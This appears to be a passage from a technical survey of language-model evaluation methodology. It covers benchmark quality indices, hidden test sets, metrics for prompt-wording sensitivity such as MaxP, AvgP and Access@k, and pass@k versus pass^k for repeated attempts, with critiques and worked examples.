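*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) combines requirements like these into a single grade for each benchmark. Its 46 criteria come from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. Fourteen concern a benchmark's design, 11 its implementation, 18 its documentation and 3 its maintenance. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. At least two members of the team reviewed each benchmark and agreed on its score.

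They graded 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for language models and similar general-purpose systems. They regarded an average of 10 as reasonably good. GPQA got 11.0, while MMLU got the lowest score, 5.5. Implementation was the weakest area, with an average of 6.1. The developers of 17 benchmarks provided no easy way to reproduce the original results, and those of another four supplied scripts for only some of those results. For 14 benchmarks, the developers reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty.

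These grades measure how well developers document and maintain a benchmark more than whether its scores are right. None of the design or implementation criteria covers whether the answer key is correct. Reuel and colleagues left out construct validity because judging it would require experts in each field. They also gave every criterion the same weight, so listing a contact person counts as much as reporting statistical uncertainty. They acknowledge that a developer could raise a grade by meeting the easy criteria.

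Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used only published scores in *Benchmark Health Index*. The first version appeared in February 2026, and a revision covers 158 benchmarks and 117 models released up to April. Their index combines three measures, each between 0 and 1.

Discrimination measures how well a benchmark separates models. It combines the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all scores with the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range.

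The second measure, anti-saturation, is mostly the room left for improvement:

*anti-saturation = 0.8 × (1 − weighted average score) + 0.2 × (1 − projected score in 30 days)*

The average gives more weight to stronger models. To estimate a model's strength, Zhu and colleagues calculate how often it beats other models on all the other benchmarks, then lower the figure somewhat if the model has few published results. The projection extends the recent trend in a straight line.

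Impact measures how widely developers of strong models report the benchmark. It is the square root of the share of total model strength that belongs to models with a score on it. The complete index is

*BHI = 0.326 × discrimination + 0.357 × anti-saturation + 0.316 × impact*

A statistical procedure sets these weights. It gives more weight to a measure that varies widely across benchmarks and correlates weakly with the other two.

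Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, ranked first with a score of 0.685 (0.661 for discrimination, 0.630 for anti-saturation and 0.771 for impact). SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, came second with 0.599. GSM8K, at 0.220, and ARC-Challenge, an older set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, at 0.163, were among the worst. MMLU ranked 126th.

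To test the index, Zhu and colleagues chose seven benchmarks widely regarded as saturated and five still in active use at the frontier. The saturated group averaged 0.225 on the index and the other group 0.605. This is weak evidence for the index, because they chose the groups partly by headroom and continued use, which the index also measures. They claim only face validity for the index.

A more serious problem is that chance differences can count as real separations. The threshold is 2% of the observed range, which is at most two percentage points. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a difference of one problem is 3.3 points and always counts as real, even though the standard error at a score of 80% is about 7 points. Zhu and colleagues show that the rankings barely change when they vary the threshold between 0.5% and 5% of the range, but even 5% is too low for a benchmark this small.

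Wrong answer keys can also make a benchmark look healthier. If models answer 95% of the items correctly but a quarter of the keys are wrong, the average score falls to about 71% and the apparent headroom grows from 5 to 29 percentage points. Correcting FrontierMath made it look less healthy by this measure.

It is also unclear whether "health" is one property. When Zhu and colleagues removed anti-saturation from the formula, benchmarks moved by an average of 16 places, and one moved by 82. Someone comparing the newest models needs a benchmark that leaves room for higher scores, while someone checking whether a small model can do school arithmetic may find GSM8K sufficient. The three separate measures are more useful to both than the total. Neither this index nor *BetterBench* can replace checking the items.

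### Hidden data and outside scrutiny

The surest protection against contamination is to keep the test items secret, but then outsiders can't check them. In July 2026 NIST began a program that takes this approach, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's *AITE Overview* describes voluntary tests on "blind data" in a sequestered environment, with common metrics and scoring supplied by NIST. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute datasets on which NIST will test leading models, and developers can submit models. The first tasks are for models that process both images and text, and they cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

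A shared hidden test makes it harder for companies to tune their models to the questions, and it tests all the models under the same conditions. But everyone else has to trust NIST and the contributors to find any mistakes. FrontierMath is a reason for caution, because its developer, Epoch AI, has made only twelve of the problems public and had to find the errors in the rest itself. NIST also warns against reading too much into early results from a small number of datasets.

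Secrecy is often incomplete as well. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send its "semi-private" games to the company's servers. It requires the companies not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. It watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private games, because a narrowing gap could mean that the semi-private games have leaked. This check is no longer useful once models score near 100% on both.

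ARC Prize keeps some test items hidden but allows some outside scrutiny through public games, open code and an academic panel that reviews its methods, though not every result. Publishing a random sample of the hidden items would let outsiders estimate the share with wrong answer keys, but the published items would then need replacing.

Keeping test problems private doesn't stop models from improving, either. Leading models reached the top of ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 although most of the problems were private. Akhtar and colleagues also found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence.

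Unsolved problems reduce the need for this secrecy, because they have no known answer to leak. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks every step, so the benchmark needs no answer key. Someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly, but outsiders can inspect a public translation. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved about two problems (3%). The test is currently so hard that it barely distinguishes the leading models.

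## Metrics for results across different prompt wordings

Even when a benchmark has correct answer keys and items the model hasn't seen, its score usually measures the model's performance with a single prompt template. An evaluator who tries several templates gets several scores and has to decide whether to report the best, the average or the whole range. Researchers have proposed metrics for each, but they disagree about whether the differences come from the models or from graders that fail to recognize a right answer in an unexpected form.

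### How rewording changes rankings

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested models with many prompt templates per task, when most benchmarks used only one. They collected about 6.5 million answers from 20 models on 39 tasks. Ten of the tasks came from LMENTRY, a set of simple word puzzles such as writing a word without a given letter. The other 29 came from two subsets of BIG-bench, with 15 from BIG-bench Hard and 14 from BIG-bench Lite.

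For LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote paraphrases of the original templates, and a researcher removed the faulty ones. That left an average of 240 templates per LMENTRY task and 175 per BIG-bench Hard task. For BIG-bench Lite, the team used 7 to 12 templates per task that other researchers had handwritten. In the main test, the team ran 16 open models on 100 items with each template, but used only the 11 largest for BIG-bench Hard. The team also ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models.

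Small edits could have large and opposite effects on different models. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the LMENTRY templates lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 points. Since no wording is easier for every model, the choice of template can change which model ranks first.

To measure how far the templates agreed on a ranking, Mizrahi and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's *W*. Suppose *m* templates each rank *n* models. Let *Rᵢ* be the sum of the ranks that model *i* receives, and *R̄* the average of those sums. Then

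*W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / [m²(n³ − n)]*

With four templates and three models, *W* is 1 if all four templates produce the same model ranking, because the rank sums are then 4, 8 and 12. If one template reverses the ranking, the sums become 6, 8 and 10, and *W* falls to 0.25. If two templates reverse it, every sum is 8 and *W* is 0.

*W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks, from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard and from 0.32 to 0.91 on BIG-bench Lite. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first with one template and ninth with another. In a separate statistical test, wording significantly affected performance on 21 of the 25 tasks in LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard. On BIG-bench Lite, which had far fewer templates, the reported p-values are below 0.05 for 7 of the 14 tasks.

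Mizrahi and colleagues also report that 15 of the 25 tasks had at least one pair of templates that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. That is weaker evidence than *W*, because 200 templates make almost 20,000 pairs, and a few are bound to produce very different rankings. Chance probably lowered *W* somewhat too, because with only 100 items per template, models a few points apart can easily swap ranks.

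### Metrics for different users

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on who will use it. They define four metrics, each computed from a model's accuracy with every template in a set.

Maximum performance (MaxP) is the accuracy with the best template. It suits a developer who is building one product, such as a program that sorts news articles by sentiment, and can use the same template for every input. Average performance (AvgP) is the mean accuracy over all templates. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it to companies that develop models and want to show how well a new one performs on paraphrased prompts.

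The other two quantities combine these:

*Sat = 1 − (MaxP − AvgP)*

*CPS = Sat × MaxP*

Sat (saturation, unrelated to benchmark saturation) is close to 1 when a model does nearly as well with an average template as with its best one. The combined performance score (CPS) is for platforms that offer many tasks or let users write prompts, such as a general chatbot. These platforms need a model that is both capable and consistent across prompts.

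Suppose two models take the same test with four templates:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | MaxP | AvgP | Sat | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Model Y | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

Model X is the better choice for a developer who can use Template 1 every time. Model Y is better on average and has the higher CPS.

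Real models can differ even more. On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first on MaxP at 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. The templates that come with a benchmark can also inflate a model's score. In the smaller test of OpenAI models, scores on the original templates were higher than the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For davinci, the oldest of the four models, the difference averaged 21 points.

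MaxP tends to rise with the number of templates tried, even if they are all equally good. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% with every template. On 100 items the standard error is about 5 points, so if the errors were independent, the best of four templates would score about 65% on average and the best of 100 about 72%. Templates tested on the same items share some of their error, so the real inflation is usually smaller. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the best-scoring template on new items, which removes the inflation. Even then, a longer search can find better templates, so MaxP compares two models fairly only if both had the same search.

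*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often changes from one evaluation to the next, and that rankings are especially unstable when the evaluation budget is small.

CPS multiplies its components only by convention. Mizrahi and colleagues compare it to the F1 score, a standard way to combine two measures of a classifier's accuracy, but F1 is a harmonic mean rather than a product. The harmonic mean of MaxP and AvgP puts Model X ahead of Model Y, 0.69 to 0.67. CPS can also fall when a model's best result improves. If the average stays at 0.60, raising the best template's score from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers CPS from 0.64 to 0.63. Reporting MaxP and AvgP separately avoids both problems and lets readers choose their own trade-off.

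### The score as a random variable

AvgP depends on which templates happen to be in the set, and on how many there are. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, set out how to choose that number. They treat a model's score as a random variable whose value depends on which meaning-preserving perturbation the evaluator draws. A perturbation might be a paraphrased instruction, a different separator between the options or a new order for the worked examples in the prompt. If *S* is the set of all such perturbations and *a(s)* is the model's accuracy under perturbation *s*, the mean and variance of the score are

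*μ₁ = (1/|S|) Σ a(s)*

*μ₂ = (1/|S|) Σ [a(s) − μ₁]²*

Nobody can list every way to phrase a prompt, so the evaluator has to estimate both numbers from a random sample. Lior and colleagues call an evaluation with *n* perturbations reliable if each estimate has less than a 10% chance of missing the true value by more than 0.01. For the mean, that is one percentage point. Their recipe has four steps:

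1. Choose the acceptable error (they suggest 0.01) and the acceptable probability of exceeding it (0.1).
2. Define the set of perturbations, for example with existing software that varies the instructions, separators and option labels.
3. Run one inexpensive reference model on a large number of perturbations (they use 100) and treat the result as the truth. Then draw smaller samples from those 100, and find the smallest sample size that stays within the acceptable error often enough.
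4. Test every model on that many random perturbations and report the distribution, for instance as a box plot that shows the median and the middle half of the scores.

The number of perturbations needed to estimate the mean score within one point 90% of the time depends mainly on how much the scores vary. A standard calculation gives about 11 perturbations for a standard deviation of 2 points and about 68 for a standard deviation of 5 points.

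The requirement for the variance is much too loose. A standard deviation of 5 points is a variance of only 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an evaluator who reported no variation would be wrong by less than 0.01 and would pass. An error margin for the standard deviation would make more sense. Step 3 also makes large samples look better than they are, because a sample of all 100 perturbations matches the supposed truth by construction.

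Lior and colleagues applied the recipe to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, on MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and the factual benchmark SimpleQA. All five models' scores varied with the perturbation, and the number of perturbations needed differed between benchmarks and between models. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B needed more than Llama 3.3 70B, so a smaller model may give a safe upper limit on the number needed for a larger one.

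Lior and colleagues conclude that there is often no definitive winner, because the models' box plots often overlapped. Overlap alone doesn't establish that. If one model scores 60%, 65% and 70% with three templates and another scores 62%, 67% and 72%, their ranges mostly overlap, but the second wins with every template. Evaluators who want to know which model is better should compare the two template by template.

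The recipe also gives every perturbation the same weight, on the grounds that all of them preserve the meaning. But people don't use all phrasings equally often, and few would type some of the separators that the software produces. With equal weights, the average score also depends on how many variants of each kind the software generates. Suppose a model scores 70% with polite requests and 50% with blunt commands. If 80 of the 100 templates are polite and the rest are blunt, the average is 66%, and if 20 are polite, it is 54%. A company can't use either figure to estimate the model's accuracy for its own customers unless the templates match the way those customers write. Lior and colleagues note that evaluators could use other weights, and a Bayesian model can correct for groups of similar prompts.

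### Estimating the whole distribution cheaply

Testing a model with 100 prompt templates on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions takes about 1.4 million answers. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which needs only a small fraction of them. It collects answers for a selection of template–question pairs in which each template and each question appears about equally often, and predicts the rest.

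The simplest version uses the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. The probability of a right answer to item *j* with template *i* is

*P = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θᵢ − βⱼ)])*

where *θᵢ* is how well the template works and *βⱼ* is how hard the item is. With *θ* = 1, the model has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. A program finds the values of *θ* and *β* that best fit the collected answers. The estimated score for each template is then the average of the real marks, where they exist, and the predicted probabilities everywhere else. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text, such as colons and line breaks, so that similar templates inform each other's estimates.

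The result is an estimated score for every template, and an evaluator can compute quantiles from these scores. Polo and colleagues suggest the median as typical performance. They interpret the 95% quantile as what an expert at writing prompts could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what an inexperienced prompt writer might get. Unlike MaxP, the 95% quantile doesn't keep rising as the evaluator adds more templates of the same kind. Because the quantiles are calculated over templates, the 5% quantile describes the worst-off 5% of users only if people phrase their requests the way the templates are phrased.

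Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on complete results for MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and LMENTRY, the last two taken from Mizrahi and colleagues' data. They hid most of the answers from the method and checked its predictions against them. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the quantiles over 100 templates using about as many answers as running two templates in full would produce. With as few as 200 answers per task, it could usually estimate the median well, but the extreme quantiles needed more, so the method saves the least work for users who care most about the worst case.

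The Rasch version assumes that a template that helps on one item helps on all of them, so it can't represent a wording that makes one question clearer and another more confusing. Such effects may partly cancel in a template's average score, which is all PromptEval is meant to estimate.

The MMLU data also show how averaging can hide sensitivity. Over all 57 subjects, the scores of the 15 open models varied little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, the gap between a model's best and worst template averaged about 10 points. Like MaxP, that gap grows with the number of templates, and a typical subject has only about 250 questions, so its scores are noisier. The template is still a bigger concern for someone choosing a model for legal questions alone than for someone comparing overall scores.

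### Whether rigid grading creates the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how evaluators mark answers. A program that looks for an exact string gives no credit for a correct answer that is worded differently. Likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options, can be just as rigid. If a template leads the model to begin with "The answer is", the probabilities of the letters A to D at the first position are a poor guide to which option it would choose.

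One study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on each of six benchmarks and, where possible, scored the results both with the usual automatic method and with a language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, compared with half a point under the judge.

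Model rankings became more stable too. Hua and colleagues measured this with the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, which is almost the same as Kendall's *W* when there are many templates:

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
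| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The two columns that cover the same four models are the fair ones to compare. The seven-model figures are higher partly because the three extra models are commercial and outperform most of the others, which makes their ranks more likely to be consistent across templates. On GPQA-Diamond, the rankings of the four open models still varied a good deal from judge to judge.

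The improvement depends on the grader recognizing a right answer however the model writes it, and the grader doesn't have to be a language model. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions gave an average rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge. Judges are also sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) found in *JudgeSense* that rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts.

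However, the experiment can't show that marking caused the whole change. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the judge read a written response, whereas the model wrote none under likelihood scoring. Some models may be steadier when they can explain themselves before choosing. The experiment also can't show how much of Mizrahi and colleagues' result came from rigid marking, because the models and benchmarks were different. For BIG-bench, Mizrahi and colleagues did use exact string matching, which they call "somewhat strict", but their rankings were least stable on LMENTRY, which has its own marking program.

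Later work supports the criticism of likelihood scoring in some settings. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored each answer option by the most probable of several paraphrases. For four large open models, this narrowed the gap between the English and Spanish versions of three benchmarks.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, got mixed results. They studied the accuracy gap between two models, *D(w)*, and how far it moves over a set of wordings *w*:

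*spread = max D(w) − min D(w)*

If one model leads another by 10 points with one wording and trails it by 5 with a different wording, the spread is 15 points. One experiment gave six open models five wordings and compared two ways of reading the answer. One took the most probable letter at the start of the response, and the other took it after a line reading "ANSWER:". On questions about graphs (networks of nodes and links), the answer line cut the median spread from 25 points to 5. On questions about molecules and musical scores, it had almost no effect. Likelihood scoring can therefore create a lot of apparent sensitivity to wording, but how much depends on the task.

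No grader could remove all of the sensitivity in the same experiment. When the models could call a program to answer the molecule questions, the median spread was 17 points, compared with 2 points when the prompt already contained the program's output. The program gave the same output under every wording, but some models called it less often under certain wordings. For example, under four wordings Qwen3-8B called a tool that counts atoms and was right each time, but under the fifth it tried to count them itself and got the answer wrong. Agents depend on many such decisions, so they can also be sensitive to rephrasing.

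### Measurements on recent models

The models in these disputes are mostly small or old. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the latter with its reasoning set to the minimum. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, and recorded how far accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each kind. The averages over the six benchmarks, in percentage points, were:

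| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding with symbols | Added context | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered every model's score, while paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by less than a point. Romanou and colleagues caution that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by putting them into standard language. Real users' rewordings could lower scores more. A single perturbation changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, although that figure includes cases where only two nearly tied models swapped places.

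Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in a model's marks into two parts:

*total variance = variance between items + average variance within an item across perturbations*

Romanou and colleagues call the second part's share of the total the model's brittleness. It was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. But they ran each prompt only once, so the second part also includes variation due to chance, and they describe it as an upper bound on the effect of the perturbations. For example, Model A from the first section, which answers every item correctly with probability 0.7 whatever the wording, would have a brittleness near 100%, while Model B, which always gets the same 140 items right, would have 0%.

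Models that reason at length seem less sensitive to the instructions around a question. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with three kinds of prompt: a plain question, one that assigned the model an expert role and a method, and one that told it to answer with only a letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the prompts, and for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 the results showed that any differences were smaller than two percentage points.

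Those two models scored about 98% or more with every prompt, so wording could make little difference. The two weakest models scored much lower, at 57% and 63%, but their scores still varied by no more than 1.5 points. One of them had scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts on a separate test of only 77 questions. That difference looked significant (p = 0.010) but did not reappear in the larger set. Some reports of prompt sensitivity based on small benchmarks may be similar chance results. However, Ku left the questions unchanged, so the experiment doesn't contradict the drops that Romanou and colleagues found.

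Prompt wording may also affect scores on open-ended tasks, where rigid answer matching can't be the cause because there is no set answer to match. *AlienBench* (2026) has models invent a creature from another planet and uses judges to score how novel it is. Across six wordings of that one-sentence request, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher with the original wording, but GPT-6 Astra scored higher with two of the others. Chance may explain part of the range, because each new wording had only ten responses per model.

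### Stable averages and unstable answers

Rewording a prompt can change many individual answers without changing accuracy much. If a rewording on a 100-question test turns 10 right answers into wrong ones and 9 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy falls by one percentage point, although 19 answers changed.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (July 2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found this pattern with 13 models on four benchmarks of facts and mathematics. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points when they paraphrased the questions. But for up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the most common verdict over all the wordings. They checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning, and they used free-form answers, so likelihood scoring can't be responsible. Verdicts also varied with the template in Hua and colleagues' own data. When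 people marked 50 questions from each benchmark, only 73% got the same verdict with all 12 templates, and on GPQA-Diamond only 52% did.

The two sides of the dispute are therefore partly measuring different things. Better grading makes average scores and rankings much steadier, as Hua and colleagues argue, but two users who word the same question differently can still get different answers.

MaxP and AvgP can't show this, because they average over items before comparing templates. In October 2026, Faghih and colleagues proposed starting from each item instead. They define an item's accessibility, *A*, as the probability that the model answers it correctly in a randomly chosen wording. For *k* random wordings, they then calculate

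*Access@k = average over items of [1 − (1 − A)ᵏ]*

*Reliable@k = average over items of Aᵏ*

Access@k is the chance that at least one of the *k* wordings succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that all of them do. An item with an accessibility of 0.8 contributes almost 1 to Access@5 but only 0.33 to Reliable@5. Access@k differs from MaxP, which uses a single template for every item.

Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most two points. In 53% of the pairs, one model was ahead on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. Some of these splits are expected when averages are so close. For *k* = 2, for example, the two metrics always add up to twice the average accessibility, so if two models have exactly the same average, the model ahead on one metric must be behind on the other. Both gaps were larger than two points and statistically significant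 in only 8 of the 118 pairs.

On BFCL, a benchmark of requests that require the model to call a tool, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average score. The share of requests solved in every wording (Reliable@5) was 9.6 points higher for GPT-5.4-Mini, but the share solved in at least one wording (Access@5) was 6.8 points lower.

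## Metrics for repeated attempts at the same question

A model can give different answers to the same question even when the wording is identical. Evaluators can run each item several times and average the results, count the item as solved if any attempt succeeds, or count it as solved only if every attempt does. The same model can get very different scores depending on the method.

### One success or all successes

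Average accuracy over runs, which many papers call pass@1, is the share of all attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts at an item succeeds, averaged over the items. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* succeed, also averaged over the items. For an item that the model solves with probability *p* on each attempt,

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

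*pass^k = pᵏ*

Access@k and Reliable@k have the same form, but their attempts use different wordings, while here the prompt stays the same.

Pass@k suits a programmer who asks for several programs and has tests to find one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every attempt affects a customer and a later success doesn't undo an earlier failure. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark of industrial maintenance, adopts pass^k because retries are impractical in a working plant. But by default it reports pass^1, which is average accuracy and doesn't measure consistency.

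Models A and B from the first section have the same average accuracy but differ sharply on the other two metrics:

| | Average accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (70% chance on every item) | 0.70 | 0.998 | 0.168 |
| Model B (always solves the same 70% of items) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With five attempts and a reliable checker, Model A solves almost every question, while Model B gains nothing from retrying. If all five attempts have to succeed, Model B is far better.

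Any other model with an average of 70% falls between these two. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the underlying inequality: when the success probability *p* varies across items, the average of *pᵏ* is at least as large as the *k*th power of the average of *p*. Evaluators therefore have to calculate pass^k for each item before averaging. Putting Model B's average of 0.7 straight into the formula would give 0.168 instead of 0.70.

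In the retail part of τ-bench, an agent talks to a customer played by another model. It succeeds only if the shop's database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the necessary information. GPT-4o's average accuracy was about 61%, and its pass^8, the average chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. With a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others much less often.

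### Estimating the metrics from a limited number of runs

Suppose a model succeeds in *c* of *n* runs on an item. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those choices contain only failures and C(*c*, *k*) contain only successes. The estimates are therefore

*pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*

*pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)*

There are 120 ways to choose three runs from ten. If six of the ten runs succeeded, four of these combinations contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 0.97 and pass^3 is 0.17. Both formulas are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero over many repetitions.

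Raising the observed success rate, *c/n*, to the power *k* overestimates pass^k, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. For Model A, whose true pass^5 is 0.168, this formula would give about 0.31 on average with five runs per item and 0.20 with twenty. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks, defines its pass^k with the same formula, although it also mentions an unbiased estimator.

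The unbiased estimates are noisy when *k* is close to *n*. If an evaluator runs Model A five times on each of 200 items, random variation between runs produces a standard error of 1.4 percentage points in its average accuracy and 2.6 points in its pass^5.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) explains that when *k* is larger than *n*, the data generally can't determine pass@k without further assumptions. A model that fails an item ten times out of ten may have no chance of ever solving it, or it may have a 5% chance per attempt, in which case ten straight failures would still happen 60% of the time. Its pass@100 would be zero in the first case and over 99% in the second.

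The formulas also assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. If an agent cancels an order on its first attempt, the evaluator has to restore the order before the second. Counting the tests run on one attempt as separate attempts is also a mistake. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) demonstrates this with two invented agents that each submit one program, which passes 40% of its tests. Using the number of tests as *n* gives a pass@5 of 0.976 for the agent with ten tests and 1.0 for the one with five.

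### An improvement that disappears with more attempts

Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b on Thinkingbox before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Average accuracy rose from about 52% to 61%, with gains in all five kinds of business. But the difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable at pass@20.

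They interpret this to mean that training mainly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve. A customer who gets one attempt would benefit from the new version, but someone with twenty attempts and a good checker would gain little. Performance on some tasks may also have worsened even though the average improved. In banking support, where accuracy rose most, the observed success rate went up on 69 tasks and down on 28, though some of those changes are due to chance.

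### Best and worst runs in conversations

Pass@k and pass^k require every attempt to count as a success or a failure. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, used measures that also work with partial credit. They ran each instruction ten times and scored each run from 0 to 100. A model's aptitude on an instruction is the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. They averaged both measures over instructions. For example, if a model's summaries for one instruction score 75 at the 90th percentile and 45 at the 10th, its aptitude on that instruction is 75 and its unreliability is 30.

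They used these measures to study what happens when people reveal what they want bit by bit. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarizing, and split each into pieces. In one setting, the model received the full instruction at once. In another, a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. For example, the user might first ask how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mention how many snowballs he needs and how fast they melt.

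Across 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, average performance was 39% lower in the gradual conversations. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model's best and worst runs on the same instruction typically differed by about 50 points. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they got all the pieces as a list in one message, so splitting the instruction caused little of the loss. Laban and Hayashi found that models often guessed the missing details too early and then relied on their own wrong answers. Restating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it got the full instruction.

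Lowering the temperature reduced unreliability much less in conversations than with single messages. When GPT-4o received the full instruction at once, setting the temperature to zero cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points. When it received the instruction gradually over a conversation, its unreliability remained at about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

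The contrast between aptitude and unreliability partly reflects how Laban and Hayashi defined them. Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers, so every run scores 0 or 100. If a model solves an item in either two or eight of ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability on that item are both 100. Aptitude on these tasks falls only when success becomes very rare. The modest drop in aptitude therefore means that models could still solve many items at least occasionally, not that they were nearly as good as before. With many runs, Model A would have an aptitude and an unreliability of 100, while Model B would average an aptitude of 70 and an unreliability of 0.

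The models are from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, so the size of the effect may differ for current models and real users.

### How often one run reverses a ranking

If results vary this much, a single run of each system may rank the wrong one first. *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by repeating each configuration up to 30 times on six benchmarks, ranging from number puzzles and programming to writing sonnets. One comparison covered 12 models with the same simple prompting method. The other covered GPT-4.1 Nano with ten reasoning strategies, which are procedures around the model such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or searching through many partial solutions.

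The distributions of scores overlapped considerably. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from several documents, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model did so in 88%. An evaluator who ran each system once would miss the better strategy 23% of the time and the better model 12% of the time, counting ties as misses. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, averaging five runs of each strategy would raise the 77% win rate to about 95%. These win rates come from one benchmark and describe performance on the same 100 questions, not on new ones.

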